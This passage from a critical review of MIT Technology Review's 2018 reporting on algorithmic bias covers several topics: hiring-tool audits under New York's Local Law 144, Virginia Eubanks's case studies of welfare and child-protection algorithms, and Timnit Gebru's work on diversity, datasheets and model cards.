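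Biometric Update, a trade publication, presented the work as a technical advance, with a record score and a clever method. It explained the paper's ideas about fairness but left out the subgroups that did not improve. The Register's *Google learns to smile, because AI's bad at it* began with harms such as women seeing ads for low-paying jobs, and called Google's work a "small step" against a persistent problem, which was the better summary of the result. But it also reported accuracy above 90 per cent for every race, which was wrong for Subgroup 1 and for people classed as "other". Neither outlet quoted anyone outside Google.

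Reporters could also have questioned the method. Ryu and colleagues wrote that they did not want to encourage software that identifies people's race or gender for its own sake. But they had to build such software to improve the smile detector, and they reported a record for classifying gender in their abstract. Another company could use that part of the work for purposes other than detecting smiles.

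### Fairness as marketing

In May 2018 the magazine ran a short item about O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA. Its founder is the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about harmful algorithms. According to the item, ORCAA examines a client's algorithm from outside and flags any bias it finds. It looks at the people who programmed the algorithm, the training data and the output. This is broader than comparing a black box with a mimic model, because the auditor can ask why the company built the system as it did.

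ORCAA had only six clients. The magazine thought more companies should hire it, because an audit was in society's interest and was also "good marketing". The magazine argued that a certificate of fairness could prove to customers that a service was equitable, effective and trustworthy.

But a company that pays for an audit as marketing wants a favourable result. If it chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor examines and publishes only good news, its certificate proves little. The item names no client, describes no finished audit and quotes no sceptic. The item did succeed as marketing for ORCAA. In mathbabe's *ORCAA featured in MIT Technology Review* (2018), O'Neil reported that the item and a piece in Wired had brought "a bunch of inquiries".

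Nearly three years later, in January 2021, ORCAA's client HireVue issued a press release about an ORCAA audit. HireVue, whose software assessed job candidates from video interviews, had been accused of bias. The release quoted ORCAA's finding that the company's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the audit covered only one test for early-career candidates, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*. ORCAA had interviewed employees, customers, candidates and fairness experts, but had not examined the code or the training data, although the magazine's item had listed both as part of an audit.

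HireVue answered that it had published the report and stated its scope, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. Those are fair points, but someone who read only the quotation would still think the auditors had cleared the whole product. MIT Technology Review was among the publications that criticised HireVue for misrepresenting the audit, so the magazine later tested a company's claim about the kind of audit it had recommended in 2018.

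O'Neil also told The Markup that most potential clients turn ORCAA down because their lawyers fear an audit will uncover a problem the company cannot fix, after which it can no longer plead ignorance. The marketing argument therefore works best for companies that expect to pass.

### An audit law in New York

One answer is to make audits compulsory, as New York City did for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

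The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The calculation covers only sex and race, so it would miss discrimination by age or disability.

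Researchers checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found published audits from only 18, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software. The researchers named their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), after this difficulty in interpreting the count. The fines are low, at $500 for a first offence and $1,500 for later ones.

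The published audits also have problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024, covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but they have published their data and code. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8. About one in six used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some of those used randomly generated scores, which cannot be used to assess the tool.

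Missing data is more common. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

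The law also lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from other companies. Gerchick's team found apparently identical results in audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. An applicant to one of these companies cannot tell how the tool performs there. Another vendor used its compulsory audit as marketing, claiming it had ensured that the vendor's screening features were free of "any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

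In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT vendor that sells to businesses worried about enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the recommended changes. DCI conducts these bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

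The department has since become more active. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, is emphasising enforcement of existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes the department's larger budget and new analytics division and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

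O'Neil still runs ORCAA, but much of her work now is for people who sue technology companies. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she traces the firm to an early case for the Illinois attorney general. She reconstructed a payday lender's practices from its data, and a judge ordered restitution. Illinois and Connecticut have passed audit laws that take effect in 2027.

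## Interviews on inequality and diversity: Virginia Eubanks and Timnit Gebru

The companies in the last three stories proposed fixing bad software with better software. In early 2018 the magazine interviewed two researchers who thought this was not enough. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, blamed American attitudes to poverty. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, worried about the lack of diversity among the people who build AI. Both pieces appear to be Snow's, as Eubanks credits Snow on her press page with the one about her book.

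### An old idea in new software

*Algorithms are Making American Inequality Worse*, published on 26 January 2018, covers Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, about three computer systems that American governments have used on poor people. In Snow's summary, the punitive view of poverty behind the poorhouses survives in today's software, which can make help harder to get and force people to hand over personal data.

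Eubanks told CityLab (2018) that nineteenth-century officials separated poor people who could not work from those they suspected of shirking, and that welfare agencies have sorted the "deserving" from the "undeserving" ever since. She said the agencies began to computerise around 1970, just after a welfare rights movement had opened their programmes to many women of colour and unmarried mothers. Nearly half of people below the poverty line were receiving aid then, while fewer than one in ten receive cash aid now. Eubanks calls the result a "digital poorhouse". The timing fits her argument, but Congress also tightened the rules, most drastically in 1996, so the decline doesn't show how much computers contributed.

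Her simplest case is Indiana, which in 2006 hired a group of companies, including IBM, to process applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Online forms and regional call centres replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers, according to NPR's *'Automating Inequality'*. The state issued a million denials in the next three years, 54 per cent more than in the previous three. The usual reason was "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", which could mean a mistake anywhere in an application of up to 120 pages, even if the state had made it. Omega Young lost her Medicaid after missing a telephone appointment while in hospital with ovarian cancer, although she had called ahead to explain. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

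The million denials do not show how many people the state wrongly refused, and the recession probably brought in more applicants of every kind. But Indiana's governor, who had argued that personal ties between caseworkers and clients invite fraud, cancelled the ten-year contract after three years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*. IBM sued and initially won, but the Indiana courts later found the company in breach and ordered it to pay $78 million. The system applied rigid rules rather than making predictions about people, and much of the harm came from removing the person who could have corrected a mistake.

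The Los Angeles system is harder to judge. The county had 58,000 homeless people and far too little housing, so from 2013 it used a survey and an algorithm to rank people by vulnerability. The survey asks whether a person trades sex for drugs or has an open arrest warrant, and a "yes" can raise the score. The county shares the answers with 168 agencies, and the police can get some of the information through an oral request alone. Eubanks also found that the system counts jail as housing, so an arrest can lower a person's place in the queue.

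Some people told Eubanks the system was a "gift from god" because it had found them a home. Its administrators told her they lacked the resources to help everyone and needed a way to choose. She replies that the shortage is a political decision, and quotes the lawyer Gary Blasi, who calls homelessness "a carpentry problem". This is a good argument for building houses, but officials still need a way to allocate the ones they have. Her objection to giving police the survey answers is more practical, because a county could rank people without sharing them.

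Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the setting of her third case, later tried ranking people for housing without interviewing them. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes the county's housing score, which uses government records to predict jail stays, psychiatric hospital stays and repeated emergency-room visits over the following year. Applicants no longer have to incriminate themselves, but they also lose the option of leaving a question blank.

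### Allegheny County's risk score

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a neglected child, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each family a risk score from 1 to 20. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the current version predicts the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. It uses data on everyone in the household, including past referrals, court cases and time in jail. If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve a decision not to.

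Eubanks told Adler-Bell (2018), in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, that the county's system was the "worst best-case scenario". The county had involved the public in the design, published the list of variables and kept control of the model, but she still considered the system one of the most dangerous she had seen. Its records cover families who use public services, but not parents who pay for therapy privately or borrow money from relatives. Poor parents therefore get more scrutiny, which produces more data and can raise their next score. The model she examined also predicted repeat calls to the hotline, and callers reported Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white ones. That objection applies less to the current version, although past referrals still count towards the score.

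In a rebuttal published on 31 January 2018, too late for Snow's story, the county denied that the tool targets poor families or automatically triggers investigations. Eubanks (2018) responded by quoting Erin Dalton, then head of the county's data office: "We definitely oversample the poor." Eubanks added that, by the county's account, using public services raised the scores of 55 per cent of families.

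The dispute over "automatically" is partly about wording. Supervisors can overrule the default, and Eubanks wrote that the county dismissed 30 per cent of the highest-risk cases as baseless. She treated this as an error rate, but a supervisor's decision to drop a case does not prove the prediction wrong. But Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page defending the program, labels the top category "mandatory screen in" and states that staff must investigate such calls.

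The county's best defence of the tool is that, without it, staff had turned away 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. These figures are only as reliable as the risk ranking used to sort the cases. Dalton has also argued that nobody should have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

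### What happened to the racial gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared nearly 80,000 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Before it, screeners investigated calls about Black children 11 percentage points more often than calls about white children. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly because screeners investigated fewer calls about Black children. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about half. Screeners also missed fewer serious cases. Calls that they dismissed but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of the total for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children.

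Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and have interests in a data consultancy. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) cites an earlier version of their study, in which the tool had closed 73 per cent of the gap in removals. The published paper puts the figure at 48 per cent. The county sees "striking alignment" between that study, one from Colorado and an evaluation it commissioned from Stanford researchers. But in the Stanford evaluation, only the reduction in the gap in cases opened for services was statistically significant, and the changes in investigations and removals could have been due to chance.

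Randomised trials elsewhere avoid the weakness of a before-and-after comparison, where other changes at the same time can affect the result. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score for only some cases. With the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. In another field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), access to a score narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, though Black children were a small part of the sample.

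Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the Allegheny tool on its own would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers who used it. This result and the previous one can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because workers with the tool may be fairer than both workers without it and the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that nobody designed the tool to work alone, but the result is still a reason to keep people involved.

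It is less clear how much freedom those people should have. The gains in Allegheny were largest among the highest-risk calls, where an investigation is the default. A score without a default may have less effect. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match the score. Eubanks had warned that limiting caseworkers' discretion could intensify bias, but in Allegheny doing so seems to have reduced the racial gap.

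That counts against her prediction about race, but her main criticism was about class. These studies compare Black children with white children, and a county could treat poor families of both races equally while still investigating them more readily than rich families. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* reports that the tool could also label households with disabled members as riskier, and that building it differently might reduce discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy.

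### Interviewing Eubanks

The magazine's headline presents Eubanks's thesis as a fact about the whole country. Her three cases can show how software harms people, but not whether it increases inequality overall. She did not choose them to be typical. She told NPR that she could have written about three systems that worked well, and she praised mRelief, a Chicago service that helps people find and claim benefits. She wanted to show how such systems look to the people they target, whose voices she found missing from debates about fair algorithms.

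Other outlets gave Eubanks similar freedom, and none quoted an official in reply. Adler-Bell openly sided with her and accused Indiana's governor of using technology to punish the poor, though Eubanks declined to attribute that motive to him. When CityLab's interviewer remarked that the Los Angeles system seemed "pretty positive at first glance", Eubanks conceded the case for setting priorities. Knowledge at Wharton pressed her for a solution, pointing out that most cities lack the staff to make such decisions by hand.

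Long answers gave Eubanks space to raise some objections herself, and she was generous about the motives of Allegheny's staff. But readers saw only the objections she thought worth raising. An article in ordinary prose makes it easier to add other people's objections, but NPR wrote up its interview that way on 19 February and did not mention the county's rebuttal, which was then nearly three weeks old.

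### Timnit Gebru on who builds AI

MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis* (2018) followed on 14 February. Snow first asked how the lack of diversity distorts AI, taking for granted that it does. Gebru answered that researchers tend to overlook problems that do not affect them, so a field without enough diversity will neglect the problems of most of the world's people.

She also recommended more varied training data, with labels for race, gender and age so that developers can test a model on each group. But no data set samples the whole world perfectly, so some bias will remain. She therefore wanted companies to publish the recommended uses, pitfalls and known biases of their data sets and models. A start-up that builds on another company's model would then have some idea of that model's weaknesses.

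Gebru said that some tasks should probably not use machine learning yet, and that the field had no standards for how accurate or fair a model must be for a particular job. Machine-learning researchers could not settle this alone. Tackling bias in health care, for instance, takes people who work in health care, and some laws need updating. Some of these proposals, such as publishing good documentation, do not depend on a company having diverse leadership.

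To support her call for urgency, Gebru said she had counted six Black people at NIPS, the field's main conference, in 2016. Someone had told her there were 8,500 attendees. Black in AI, the organisation she then founded with Rediet Abebe, gives the total as 5,500 and includes Gebru in the six. The lower total is more plausible, because attendance was between 5,000 and 6,000 that year and reached about 8,000 only in 2017. The magazine could have checked this, but the correction hardly affects her point, since six people are 0.07 per cent of 8,500 and 0.11 per cent of 5,500. The count of six is more uncertain than the total, because one person walking around a large conference will not see everybody.

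### Do diverse teams build fairer software?

The interview was introduced as explaining "how diversity can counteract" bias, but the interviewer never asked for evidence that it does. The most direct test came later, in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). The researchers had about 400 AI engineers build programs to predict people's mathematics scores, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and advice. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

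Everyone in that experiment had the same assignment, so it could not test Gebru's claim about which problems researchers choose. Evidence from medicine supports her claim. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who Do We Invent For?*, found that all-female teams of inventors were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to patent inventions for women's health. The choice of topic may therefore be a better reason to want diverse researchers than expecting them to write fairer code.

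The interview doesn't mention Gebru's own example, *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with Joy Buolamwini of MIT and which appeared the same month. Buolamwini had found that face-detection software missed her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Gebru tested three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Africa and Europe. The programs misidentified the gender of at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misidentified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini had a personal reason to think of this test, though a researcher of any race could have run it. When she and Deborah Raji repeated it the following year, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of about 31 per cent for the same group.

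### Documentation, and Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru and six colleagues set out her proposal for documenting data sets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The makers of a data set would answer standard questions about why they created it, whom it represents, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. The idea came from electronics, where even simple components come with a sheet describing their properties and proper use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, proposed similar documentation for finished models, with separate results for different groups.

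By then Gebru had moved to Google, where she and Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and several others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They objected, among other things, that developers were gathering more text than anyone could document. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Hiring people who notice different problems does little good if their employer can stop them from publishing what they find. Gebru set conditions for complying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google cut off her access at once and said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing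 her of breaking its security rules.

Model cards remained in use after the dispute, and large developers now publish them, or longer documents called system cards, with most major releases, though not always on time. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Data sets remain much harder to examine. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard. Developers averaged about 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed the criteria, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

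Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. The summary mainly covers where the data came from, whereas Gebru had also asked for information on recommended uses and known biases.
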